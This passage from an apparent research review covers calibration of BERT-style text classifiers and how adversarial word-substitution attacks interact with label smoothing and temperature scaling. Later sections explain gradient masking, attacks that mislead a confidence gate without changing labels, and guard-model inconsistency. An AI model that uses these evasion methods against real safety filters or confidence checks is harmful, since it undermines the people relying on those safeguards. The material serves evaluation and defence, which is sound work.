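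The amount of training probably explains much of the difference between these studies. Kong and colleagues trained on only 7,010 posts for those 15 categories, for up to ten passes. Desai and Durrett trained on 549,368 SNLI pairs for at most three passes, and stopped early if results on held-out data got worse. Chen and colleagues tracked RoBERTa and T5 during training and found that confidence keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, so training for longer than necessary creates the overconfidence that smoothing then removes.

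### Better calibrated or more accurate?

A classifier can have a low ECE on HellaSWAG and still be wrong most of the time. The smoothed RoBERTa's probabilities accurately reflected a success rate of around 42%, which helps someone decide whether to trust it, but it didn't necessarily answer more questions correctly. Desai and Durrett showed better calibration on some new text, but they give no accuracy for their smoothed models, so their results don't show whether accuracy improved too.

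Dan and Roth (2021) do report accuracy in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*. They compared BERT-base with smaller versions, down to one with 4 million parameters, on the first two dataset pairs.

| Trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI | Smallest model | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary | 47.7% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy, smoothed | 56.6% | 71.4% |
| ECE, ordinary | 19.6 | 7.3 |
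| ECE, in-domain temperature | 18.3 | 4.1 |
| ECE, smoothed | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The small models were about as well calibrated as BERT-base on familiar text but much worse calibrated on new text, and smoothing helped them most. For the smallest model, only part of the improvement came from lower confidence. Its accuracy also rose by nearly nine points, which by itself closes much of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

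This is the best evidence that smoothing improves accuracy under domain shift. Dan and Roth state that it did so for all their models, but their table has one exception, the smallest model on TwitterPPDB, where accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.6%. They also don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs. In twelve later tests on new text by Chen and colleagues, smoothing raised accuracy four times, lowered it seven times and left it unchanged once, always by less than two points. The gain may be limited to small models or to the shifts that Dan and Roth used.

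### Methods that do more than lower confidence

Fine-tuning may cause part of the problem. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured RoBERTa's calibration before fine-tuning, on its original task of filling in hidden words. Its ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 on text from seven sources. They then fine-tuned it to compare pairs of Quora questions. Throughout training, it was more confident on Wikipedia passages, which contain no such pairs, than on the Quora questions. After three passes through the data, its confidence on the Wikipedia passages was nearly 100%.

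Their remedy is to keep training the classifier on RoBERTa's original task, predicting hidden words, while it learns from labelled pairs. The hidden words come from Wikipedia text, and a penalty applies if the classifier's predictions for them drift from those of the original RoBERTa. On TwitterPPDB, this lowered the ECE from 10.1 to 1.3, far below what smoothing or an in-domain temperature had achieved, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. On HellaSWAG, it lowered the ECE from 8.8 to 5.2.

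He and colleagues then added label smoothing to this method. On HellaSWAG, where the model was still clearly overconfident, the ECE fell further, to 1.6. On MNLI and TwitterPPDB, where it was already close to calibrated, smoothing raised the ECE from 1.2 to 1.9 and from 1.3 to 2.2. Accuracy changed by less than a point in each case.

Kong and colleagues instead trained on two kinds of artificial example. To make the first kind, they shifted a training text's word vectors slightly, so that the network's internal representation moved towards that of another text, and mixed a tenth of the other text's label into the target. To make the second, they shifted the vectors ten times as far, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trained the network to spread its probability over all labels. The method reduced the ECE on newsgroup posts in all 20 categories from 11.6 to 4.4, compared with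 6.2 for label smoothing and 8.2 for temperature scaling.

They also tested whether low confidence flagged film reviews, which fit none of the newsgroup labels. On their detection score, ordinary BERT got 22, temperature scaling 33, smoothing 41 and their method 64. The score counts only thresholds up to 0.5, so a method can score better just by lowering confidence. Without the second kind of example, which stands in for unfamiliar text, their method scored 44, only slightly better than smoothing, so most of its advantage came from training on those examples.

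Chen and colleagues also trained a second model on held-out examples to predict whether the classifier's answer was right, and used its prediction as the confidence. For RoBERTa on Amazon reviews, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 91% to 4%, while confidence in right answers fell only from 99% to 79%. Smoothing never separated right and wrong answers this well. But the second model learns from familiar text, so it is also subject to domain shift. On film reviews from SST-5 its confidence was far too low, averaging 32% against an accuracy of 70%, and the ECE rose from 24 to 46.

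Xiao and colleagues, the main source on focal loss under domain shift, compared five training losses for BERT on three pairs of familiar and new text: film and restaurant reviews, MNLI and SNLI, and SWAG and HellaSWAG. They recommend focal loss because its ECE was competitively low on both kinds of text in all three tasks. Among methods applied after training, they recommend temperature scaling, which reduced calibration error more on new text than on familiar text. Averaging five separately fine-tuned models helped less than it does for image classifiers, possibly because all five start from the same pre-trained weights and make similar mistakes.

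*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate an encoder after training, and the evidence supports this for text from the training source. A classifier can also adapt to a new source if some unlabelled text from it is available. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests this for a milder shift, in which the source stays the same but some labels become more common. Most of the systems it compares had the lowest calibration error when temperature scaling was combined with a correction for each label, and the probabilities were then adjusted to match the new label frequencies, estimated from the unlabelled texts. The shift raised the ECE of DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer relative of BERT, by at most one point.

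### When the annotators disagree

All these ECE figures count one label as correct and the rest as wrong. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that many texts have no single right label. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that a premise entails a hypothesis and 40 say that it is neutral. A classifier that gives entailment a probability of 0.6 matches human opinion exactly. But ECE counts the classifier's answer as fully correct because it matches the majority label, and so treats the missing 0.4 as underconfidence.

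They demonstrated this on about 1,500 SNLI pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, using 100 new labels collected for each pair. A hypothetical classifier that predicts each label's exact share of the votes had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.14 without temperature scaling and 0.03 with it, so the hypothetical classifier scored worst even though its predictions matched the human votes exactly.

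Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance, from 0 to 1, between the classifier's probabilities and the human votes on each pair. Temperature scaling reduced this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It led to fewer very large errors, but also fewer near-exact matches with the votes.

They chose these pairs because annotators disagreed about them, so the effect on SNLI as a whole must be smaller. It still matters for the comparison on SNLI and MNLI, because ECE may count some of the smoothed model's lower confidence as error where people would also be unsure. This only partly defends smoothing, which moves the same share of probability away from the chosen label whether or not annotators agree on a pair.

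## Word-substitution attacks: does label smoothing resist them or hinder the search

In a word-substitution attack, an attacker replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier errs. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, found that these attacks fail more often against classifiers trained with label smoothing. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks also fail more often against classifiers with deliberately distorted confidence, even though those classifiers are no harder to fool. Both findings can be right because an attack success rate counts only the adversarial examples that a search finds, and the search can miss many others.

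### How the attacks search

Both studies use the TextFooler attack, which deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. It then works down the ranking, trying synonyms for each word and keeping the one that lowers the confidence most, until the label flips or the words run out. BAE works similarly but takes its replacements from a BERT-style model that fills in hidden words. TextFooler and BAE are black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's outputs. SemAttack is a white-box attack, which uses the network's gradients to search for a change in the word vectors that alters the prediction.

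The replacements don't always preserve the meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, BAE changes the film review "at once half-baked and overheated" to "at once warm and overheated", and ordinary BERT's prediction changes. "Warm" is hardly a synonym of "half-baked", so it is debatable whether a good classifier should have kept the same label.

### Smoothed BERT under attack

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version, once with ordinary targets and once with heavy label smoothing (α = 0.45 in Müller and colleagues' formula). They attacked up to 1,000 test examples from each dataset, leaving out those the classifier got wrong before the attack. The table gives the attack success rates for BERT without and with smoothing. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, AG News contains news stories in four categories, and MR, like SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews.

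| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.38% → 88.92% | 57.11% → 53.42% | 86.41% → 54.05% |
| Yelp | 99.32% → 92.90% | 55.35% → 45.14% | 93.55% → 36.17% |
| AG News | 88.26% → 77.47% | 74.83% → 62.82% | 52.65% → 30.49% |
| SNLI | 96.50% → 96.15% | 74.95% → 74.82% | 99.11% → 91.94% |
| MR | 92.54% → 92.00% | 62.09% → 61.17% | 83.18% → 76.34% |

Smoothing lowered every success rate in the table, and accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than a point. The standard deviation over three training runs was below 2%, so the black-box results on SNLI and MR could easily be noise. Among the other models, smoothing raised the success rate in two cases. BAE's rate against ALBERT on SST-2 rose from 60.15% to 65.02%, and TextFooler did slightly better against a smoothed DistilBERT on MR.

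Even where label smoothing helped against TextFooler, the classifier remained easy to fool. BERT classified about 92% of the SST-2 reviews correctly before the attack. Smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from 96.38% to 88.92%, which raised accuracy under attack from about 3.3% to about 10.2%. Accuracy under SemAttack rose much more, from 12.5% to 42.3%.

The benefit of label smoothing shrank under domain shift. For BERT trained on MR and attacked on SST-2, TextFooler's success rate stayed at 90.9%. For BERT trained on SNLI and attacked on MNLI, it fell from 94.82% to 92.79%, and accuracy before the attack fell from 73.4% to 72.1%. SemAttack was again the exception on one pair of datasets. Its success rate against BERT trained on SST-2 and attacked on Yelp fell from 95.80% to 68.17%.

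Label smoothing also lowered the models' confidence on adversarial examples that fooled them. On SST-2 under TextFooler, average confidence in the wrong label fell from 78% to 64%. Yang and colleagues correctly describe this as a reduction in overconfident errors, but smoothing lowers confidence on all text. Suppose ordinary BERT has 98% confidence on a typical intact review. A temperature of about 3.1 would reduce that to 77.5%, the target that smoothing sets for the correct label, and would reduce 78% to about 60%. The drop on fooled examples is therefore no larger than uniform softening would produce, and is not evidence that the smoothed model is better at recognising attacks.

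### A resistant model with poor calibration

Yang and colleagues present smoothing as a tool for both robustness and calibration, but they report no calibration error for their models. At α = 0.45, calibration was probably poor. With two labels, the target probability for the correct label is 0.55 + 0.45/2 = 0.775. Training toward this target discourages higher confidence, yet the network classifies 92% of SST-2 reviews and 98% of Yelp reviews correctly, so it is probably underconfident by at least 15 points on SST-2 and 20 on Yelp. On AG News, which has four labels, the target is 0.66 and the accuracy is 95%.

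This is an inference from the targets, but some of the reported figures fit it. On SST-2, successful adversarial examples from a second white-box attack had an average confidence of 98.75% in ordinary BERT and 76.35% in smoothed BERT. The smoothed figure is just below the 77.5% target, which seems to cap the model's confidence even when an attack pushes the text well past the point where the label flips.

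The experiments with lighter smoothing help separate resistance from calibration. Yang and colleagues also tried α = 0.1 and adversarial label smoothing, which gives all of α to the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. These are the results for BERT on AG News.

| Training | Target for the correct label | TextFooler success | Confidence when fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 88.26% | 59.0% |
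| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.925 | 78.39% | 55.2% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.45 | 0.663 | 77.47% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial smoothing, α = 0.45 | 0.55 | 77.74% | 32.9% |

Light smoothing, which sets a target confidence close to the model's accuracy, gave nearly all of the benefit. Making the model far less confident added about a point at most. On SST-2, by contrast, α = 0.1 lowered the attack success rate only to 94.4%, and most of the improvement came with heavier smoothing, which probably worsened calibration. Resistance to attack therefore doesn't consistently rise or fall with calibration. These experiments show an effect of training on smoothed labels, but that training changes the network in several ways at once, so they don't isolate the effect of better calibration.

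### A change of temperature that stops the attack

Raina and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the same film reviews that Yang and colleagues call MR. They divided its logits by either a very small temperature, which made it extremely confident, or a very large one, which brought its confidence down to almost exactly one half. Neither change alters any predicted label, so every text that fools the original model also fools both rescaled versions.

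Yet accuracy for the extremely confident copy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler and from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS, another word-substitution attack. Under DeepWordBug, which changes characters, it rose from 20.11% to 65.60%. Under BAE it rose only from 31.39% to 37.71%. Raina and colleagues call this an "illusion of robustness".

The explanation is that the attack searches by following changes in the model's confidence. If nearly every version of a text gets a confidence of 1.0, deleting "dull" changes the confidence as little as deleting "the". The attack then ranks the words badly, substitutes unimportant ones and fails. Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked each review's words on the original model and on the extremely confident copy. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

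Researchers who work on images call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The same kind of failure made label smoothing look like a strong defence for image classifiers until attackers used better searches.

### How extreme the confidence has to be

Rounding probably accounts for much of the effect, at least for TextFooler. With two labels, changing the temperature doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. TextFooler chooses words by comparing confidences, so with exact arithmetic it would make the same choices at any temperature. But computers usually store these probabilities to about seven digits. Suppose a review's two logits differ by 4, and deleting the most important word reduces the difference to 3. The confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, which TextFooler can detect. At a temperature of 0.1, the differences are 40 and 30, and both confidences round to exactly 1, so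 TextFooler can't detect the change.

The low-confidence copy fits this account. Its average confidence was 50.00007%, only about a dozen distinguishable steps above one half. Those steps were apparently enough to guide TextFooler's search, since accuracy under attack rose only from 17.82% to 20.98%. Low confidence can have a stronger masking effect on other data. On AG News, it raised accuracy under attack from 31.63% to 59.17%, while extremely high confidence raised it to 84.79%.

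Ordinary overconfidence doesn't seem to hinder TextFooler. The original DeBERTa was overconfident, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 89%. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated it and four adversarially trained versions that weren't extremely confident, accuracy under TextFooler changed by at most 0.03 points.

Extreme confidence can also arise by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that Raina and colleagues tested, almost always predicted with a confidence near 100%. They traced this to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length. Normally the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero, which slows training, but with rescaling, training presumably keeps pushing the logits apart at the same rate. Adding this step to otherwise ordinary training raised average confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%. Someone who tested only the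 finished model might have concluded that the training method made it much more robust.

### Attacking a recalibrated copy

An evaluator who can see the logits can remedy this easily. They fit a temperature on held-out examples, attack a copy of the model that uses it, and then feed the adversarial texts to the original model, which assigns the same labels as the copy. A more thorough version searches for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. Raina and colleagues ran this search with DeepWordBug on validation data, then used the chosen temperature for all four attacks.

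| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes | Accuracy under TextFooler | With a fitted temperature | With a temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.82% | 17.80% | – |
| Extremely high confidence | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% |
| Extremely low confidence | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% |
| Rescaled gradients | 47.22% | 18.79% | – |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% |

The extremely confident copy's gain under TextFooler disappeared. Under DeepWordBug, its accuracy fell from 65.60% to 21.64%, within two points of the original model's. DDi-AT had an apparent gain of nearly 39 points under TextFooler and kept at most one of them. Under PWWS, the other word-substitution attack, it kept two or three points of its gain.

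A fitted temperature did not help against the copy with extremely low confidence, because the fitting failed. Average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Undoing such a large temperature requires dividing the logits by a number very close to zero, and the optimiser never reached one. The search did reach such a value, which brought accuracy back to 17.82%. An evaluator should therefore check that the recalibrated copy has sensible confidences before concluding that a defence has passed. The published calibration errors can't be used for this check, because the original model's ECE of about 49% is impossible given its reported accuracy and average confidence.

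Reusing adversarial examples made for another model was a much weaker attack. Under TextFooler, DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.47% on texts made to fool the original DeBERTa and 18.36% on texts made using a recalibrated copy of DDi-AT itself. Transfer worked much better in Fu and colleagues' experiment on images, but for text, a failed transfer attack is poor evidence that a defence works.

### Would the gains from smoothing survive?

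Yang and colleagues don't report recalibrating their models before the attacks, and neither do Wang and Lin (2025), who tested label smoothing on a larger scale in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. Wang and Lin's results do support the basic finding. Smoothing raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of four models, four classification datasets and two attacks, by between half a point and 15 points. For BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 6.59% to 12.25%. That gain of 5.66 points is close to the seven points calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures.

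On MR, Wang and Lin found an increase from 3.94% to 13.60% under TextFooler, whereas Yang and colleagues found almost none. Wang and Lin trained for four passes with learning rates at least twice as high. This may have made their ordinary model more overconfident, leaving more for smoothing to correct, but neither study tested that explanation.

The black-box gains on two-label tasks would probably remain after recalibration. Smoothed BERT's confidence on SST-2 is likely to be around 0.75, far from values where rounding would erase the differences between substitutions. Rescaling its logits would therefore not change which substitutions TextFooler chooses, and the success rate would stay near 89%. With three or four labels, temperature scaling can change which substitution ranks highest, so the results on SNLI and AG News are harder to predict.

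Even then, the resistance might not be real, because smoothing could flatten the confidence in a way that no temperature can undo. With two labels and α = 0.45, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of log(0.775/0.225) ≈ 1.24 and rises again beyond it. Training therefore encourages the network to give mildly and strongly positive reviews nearly the same score. If a review contains four words of praise, deleting one may not lower the confidence noticeably, even though replacing all four would flip the label. A temperature scales every difference by the same factor, so it can't restore a ranking of words that the scores don't contain. A search that tries many combinations of substitutions, without relying on small changes in confidence, would better test whether the resistance is real.

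Yang and colleagues also found that the adversarial texts that fooled smoothed models were of lower quality. On SST-2 under TextFooler, their average similarity to the originals fell from 0.800 to 0.779, and they were less fluent as measured by a language model. This could mean that fooling a smoothed model requires larger changes, but a search guided by a poor signal would also produce worse substitutions.

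### Why SemAttack looks suspicious

The large gain against SemAttack is the most likely of the gains to be partly illusory. SemAttack optimises a change to the word vectors, balancing the size of the change against its effect on the prediction. Smoothing shrinks the logits, which could tip this balance towards changes too small to flip the label. If so, rescaling the logits would restore some of the attack's strength.

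*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the main study of this problem in image classifiers, lists several warning signs. One is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, which have more information and should be at least as strong. Smoothed BERT clearly shows this sign on Yelp, where the black-box attack TextFooler succeeds 93% of the time and the white-box attack SemAttack only 36%. Against ordinary BERT, their success rates were 99% and 94%. For more than half of the reviews that smoothed BERT classifies correctly, TextFooler finds a successful substitution that SemAttack misses.

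*Obfuscated Gradients* warns that this sign is not conclusive, and attacks are harder to compare on text than on images. Two image attacks can have the same limit on how much each pixel may change, but TextFooler and SemAttack draw on different sets of replacement words, so one may find a text that the other is not allowed to produce. TextFooler also beat SemAttack by 36 points on AG News without label smoothing, when there was no particular reason to suspect masked gradients.

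The second white-box attack searches for a probability distribution over substitutions and then samples texts from it. Smoothing lowered its success rate from 98.38% to 82.94% on SST-2 and from 98.63% to 68.88% on AG News. These reductions are larger than TextFooler's, which again suggests that smoothing specifically interferes with gradients. But the attack's success rate on SST-2 was still 29 points higher than SemAttack's, so at least part of SemAttack's failure seems specific to its own search.

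### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also looked for a defence that would still work after recalibration. They divided the logits by a large temperature during training and removed the division afterwards. At a training temperature of 200, the network has to produce far larger logits to reach a given probability. Without the division, these logits make the finished model extremely confident, which masks attacks just as before.

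Such a model was 56.62% accurate under TextFooler, but only 26.83% accurate after recalibration. The comparable model trained at a temperature of 1 was 18.79% accurate, so roughly four fifths of the apparent gain was illusory and about eight points remained. The gain after recalibration was larger under PWWS (ten points) and DeepWordBug (14 points), while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. High temperatures also improved the results of several adversarial training methods against attacks they had not trained on.

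This benefit didn't appear on every dataset. On a dataset of tweets labeled by emotion, a training temperature of 20 made almost no difference under TextFooler. On the full AG News dataset, it lowered accuracy under attack from 29.46% to 23.50%, though it helped when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the articles.

Raina and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger logits put each text further from the boundary between labels, and they leave a rigorous explanation to later work. Larger logits alone can't make a classifier more robust, because if the gap between two logits and the effect of each word on that gap both grow 200-fold, the same substitutions still flip the label. Robustness improves only if the gap grows more than the effect of the words.

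Wang and Lin report much larger gains from this method. With a training temperature of 10, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 6.59% to 41.63%, about six times the increase from label smoothing. They attribute the gain to softer predictions, but if they removed the temperature at test time, as Raina and colleagues do, the predictions were sharper than usual. For BERT on the MR reviews at the same training temperature, Wang and Lin gained 31 points and reported no recalibration, while Raina and colleagues gained five points after recalibrating. The two groups' ordinary models had different accuracies under attack, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Still, most of Wang and Lin's gain may be the illusion of robustness that Raina and colleagues warned about.

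They also propose a variant that adjusts the temperature by half the entropy of each prediction. With two labels, this adds at most 0.35 to a temperature of 10, so the extra gains they report for it on two-label tasks, about four points at most, warrant caution. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) makes a similar claim for images. It reports "enormous robustness" from high training temperatures against gradient-based attacks, but extreme logits can disable these attacks.

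### The evaluation rule

Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test include attacks on a temperature-scaled copy of the model. To compare calibration methods, an evaluator would therefore recalibrate copies of both the ordinary model and the calibrated one, attack the copies, and count how many of the resulting texts each original model misclassifies. The copies need at least a fitted temperature, but a search over temperatures is better if the evaluator can run the extra attacks. The lowest accuracy that any of these attacks produces is the fairest estimate of robustness, though it may still be too high, since a stronger search could find more successful attacks.

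Temperature scaling itself therefore does not count as a defence, but some measures can make it look like one. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examines how often guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of chatbots for harmful content, label a text and its paraphrase differently. Scaling does not change the overall share of these inconsistencies, but it can change the share within a given confidence range by moving predictions between ranges. An evaluator who looked only at high-confidence predictions might therefore see better robustness even though no label had changed.

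*JevAdvBench* (2026) applies several kinds of attack to Jev, a text decision model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. Added distractor sentences, synonym substitutions and standard search-based attacks hardly affect it. A model trained for calibration can therefore resist the classic attacks, but calibration may not be the reason, since Jev differs from a fine-tuned BERT in much more than its confidence. The benchmark accounts for random variation in the model's answers and attacks only questions that Jev answered correctly before the attack. It also attacks the confidence gate, the rule by which a system declines to act on low-confidence answers.

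### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can defeat such a gate without changing the predicted label. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images so that a classifier kept its prediction but reported a misleading confidence. One version lowers the confidence, one raises it, one sets it at random, and the most damaging lowers it on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones.

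A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 88% and an ECE of 0.052. An attack that lowered the model's confidence raised the ECE to 0.540, with an average of only 74 queries per image, and the most damaging version raised it to 0.606. Accuracy stayed the same, so a conventional robustness test would not have detected the attacks. Standard methods for detecting adversarial examples also did worse on these images. One detector separated ordinary black-box attacks from clean images perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.71 when the attack just lowered the confidence.

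The theoretical maximum is higher still. If a classifier with K labels is right on a share q of its inputs, the worst case gives every right answer a confidence of 1/K and every wrong answer a confidence of 1. The calibration error is then

q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

For a two-label sentiment classifier with 92% accuracy, that would be 0.54, even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated before the attack.

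Obadinma and colleagues tested only images, and word substitutions give an attacker less precise control than pixel changes. But TextFooler's search already lowers the classifier's confidence one word at a time. If it runs out of words to replace before the label changes, the standard measure counts the attack as a failure, even though confidence may have fallen far enough for a confidence threshold to reject a correct answer.

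## Rejecting doubtful inputs: what calibration does to the ranking of confidence

In selective classification, a developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system passes any input that falls below it to a person. This depends on how the classifier ranks inputs by confidence, because the inputs that should be rejected need lower confidence than the others. ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, rather than the quality of this ranking. Calibrating a classifier can therefore leave its ranking unchanged, and some calibration methods make the ranking worse.

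### Level and order

Coverage and risk describe a system with a confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten reviews right. If its two mistakes have the lowest confidences, a threshold just above them gives 80% coverage and no errors. If one mistake has the highest confidence and the other has the lowest, every threshold that accepts any reviews accepts the high-confidence mistake, and the risk never falls below 11%. The accuracy is 80% in both cases, and the ECE is also the same if all ten confidences fall into one bin.

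The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.03 for the first ranking and 0.30 for the second. The AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones is 1 for the first ranking and 0.5 (chance) for the second.

Calibration makes a threshold easier to choose. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, accepting only predictions with confidence above 0.95 keeps the risk below 5% on text like that used for calibration. But an engineer can also find a suitable threshold from the risk-coverage curve on held-out labelled examples, and temperature scaling needs those examples anyway. Poorly calibrated confidences can also still rank predictions well. Xia and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that takes the true probability of its predicted label and raises it to the 1,000th power. Its confidences would be far too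 low, but it would still reject inputs in the best possible order.

### What a temperature does to the order

With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change the order. The confidence depends only on the gap d between the two logits,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

and it rises with d for every positive T. A confidence of 0.9 before scaling corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, and at T = 2 the same gap gives 0.75. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 therefore rejects exactly the same inputs as before. The risk at each level of coverage stays the same, as does the AUROC against any kind of bad input. For a sentiment classifier or a paraphrase detector, this settles the question without an experiment.

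With three labels, changing the temperature T can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, at T = 1, an input with logits (2, 1, −5) has confidence 0.73 and one with logits (2, 0.2, 0.2) has confidence 0.75. At T = 5, their confidences are 0.48 and 0.42, so the first now ranks higher.

To see why, let g_k be the distance from the top logit down to logit k. The confidence is then

1 / Σ exp(−g_k/T),

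where the sum includes the top logit itself, at distance zero. At a low temperature the nearest rival dominates the sum. It is 1 below the top for the first input and 1.8 below for the second, which favours the second. At a high temperature exp(−g/T) is close to 1 − g/T, so the confidence is approximately

1 / (K − (sum of the distances)/T).

Now the sum of the distances decides the order. It is 8 for the first input and 3.6 for the second, because the first input's third label is far behind.

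These two inputs swap places at a temperature of about 1.16, well within the range used for calibration. Larger differences in confidence can also reverse. Suppose RoBERTa gives a scrambled sentence pair a confidence of 0.95, with nearly all the rest on one other label, and an intact pair 0.98, with the rest split evenly. At the temperature of 3.21 that Gupta and colleagues used, the scrambled pair's confidence falls to about 0.71 and the intact pair's to 0.68. Other combinations of logits would shift the ranking in the opposite direction, so with three or more labels, whether a temperature helps has to be measured.

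### Why ODIN uses a temperature of 1,000

The image detector ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses this reordering. It computes confidence at a very high temperature, which ranks images by how far the top logit is above the average of the other logits. It also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence, because this change tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN then labels images whose confidence is still below a threshold as OOD.

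ODIN was tested at temperatures from 1 to 1,000. One test used a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar images. At a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, plain confidence let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and ODIN at T = 1,000 let through 4.3%. The AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.991. It rose from 0.830 to 0.971 when the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.929 to 0.942 for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

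These figures reflect the combined effect of the temperature and the pixel changes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes more of the improvement to the temperature, and notes that its exact value hardly matters once it is high enough. That fits the approximation above, in which T no longer affects the order once it is very large.

ODIN's confidences can't be read as probabilities. With ten classes and T = 1,000, an image whose top logit is 10 above all the others gets a confidence of 0.1009, and one whose top logit is 5 above them gets 0.1005. The DenseNet was right on about 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so its ECE at this temperature would be about 0.85. Calibration requires a temperature, usually a fairly mild one, that brings confidence into line with accuracy, while detection requires whatever temperature best separates in-distribution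 from out-of-distribution inputs, even if the confidences no longer mean anything. On a two-label text task, ODIN's temperature would not change the ranking of inputs by confidence.

### The uneven push of label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the network itself, so it can affect the ranking of confidences even with two labels. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing makes the ranking worse in practice, although in theory a network that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would have lower confidences in the same order. They attribute the worse ranking to the gradients that train the logits.

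For a given input, let q_k be the true probability of label k and p_k the network's probability for it. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − q_k. Smoothing replaces q_k with (1 − α)q_k + α/K, which changes the slope to p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K. Subtracting the first slope from the second leaves

α(q_k − 1/K).

For the predicted label, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. The extra push on the top logit is therefore

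α(1 − 1/K − P_error).

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so smoothing pushes the top logit down when the gradient it adds is positive. With α = 0.1 and three labels, that added gradient is 0.062 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong, but only 0.007 for one with a 60% chance. At an 80% chance, it is −0.013, so smoothing pushes the top logit up.

Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.9 on two inputs. It fits the first well and is nearly always right on similar inputs, but it fits the second badly and is usually wrong on inputs like it. Smoothing lowers the top logit of the first and barely changes that of the second, so the likely mistake then ranks above the likely correct prediction in confidence.

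This explanation depends on the network fitting some inputs better than others. It also concerns gradients during training, while the ranking matters on new data. Xia and colleagues therefore tested one of its consequences on held-out images. If smoothing lowers the top logit mainly on correct predictions, then at the same confidence, wrong predictions should have higher top logits than correct ones. They found this difference in networks trained with smoothing, but in ordinary networks the top logits were similar for wrong and correct predictions.

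### Confident mistakes on ImageNet and on film reviews

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, varying only α. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks classified every image. But as the confidence threshold rose, the unsmoothed networks soon made fewer errors, and the more heavily smoothed networks did worse. When only 1% of the accepted images could be errors, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero, because even its most confident predictions included mistakes, as in the second ranking of the ten reviews.

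They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted only the most confident 10% of predictions. These are the results for the ResNet-50.

| Smoothing | Sketches accepted | Error rate on accepted sketches | Error rate on everything accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 8.5% |
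| α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 10.0% |

The vision transformer showed the same pattern less strongly, with the overall error rate rising from 1.4% to 6.0%. The sketches are a domain shift, and smoothing often improves the ECE of text classifiers under domain shift. A model can evidently be less confident on average on new data and still make more mistakes among its most confident predictions.

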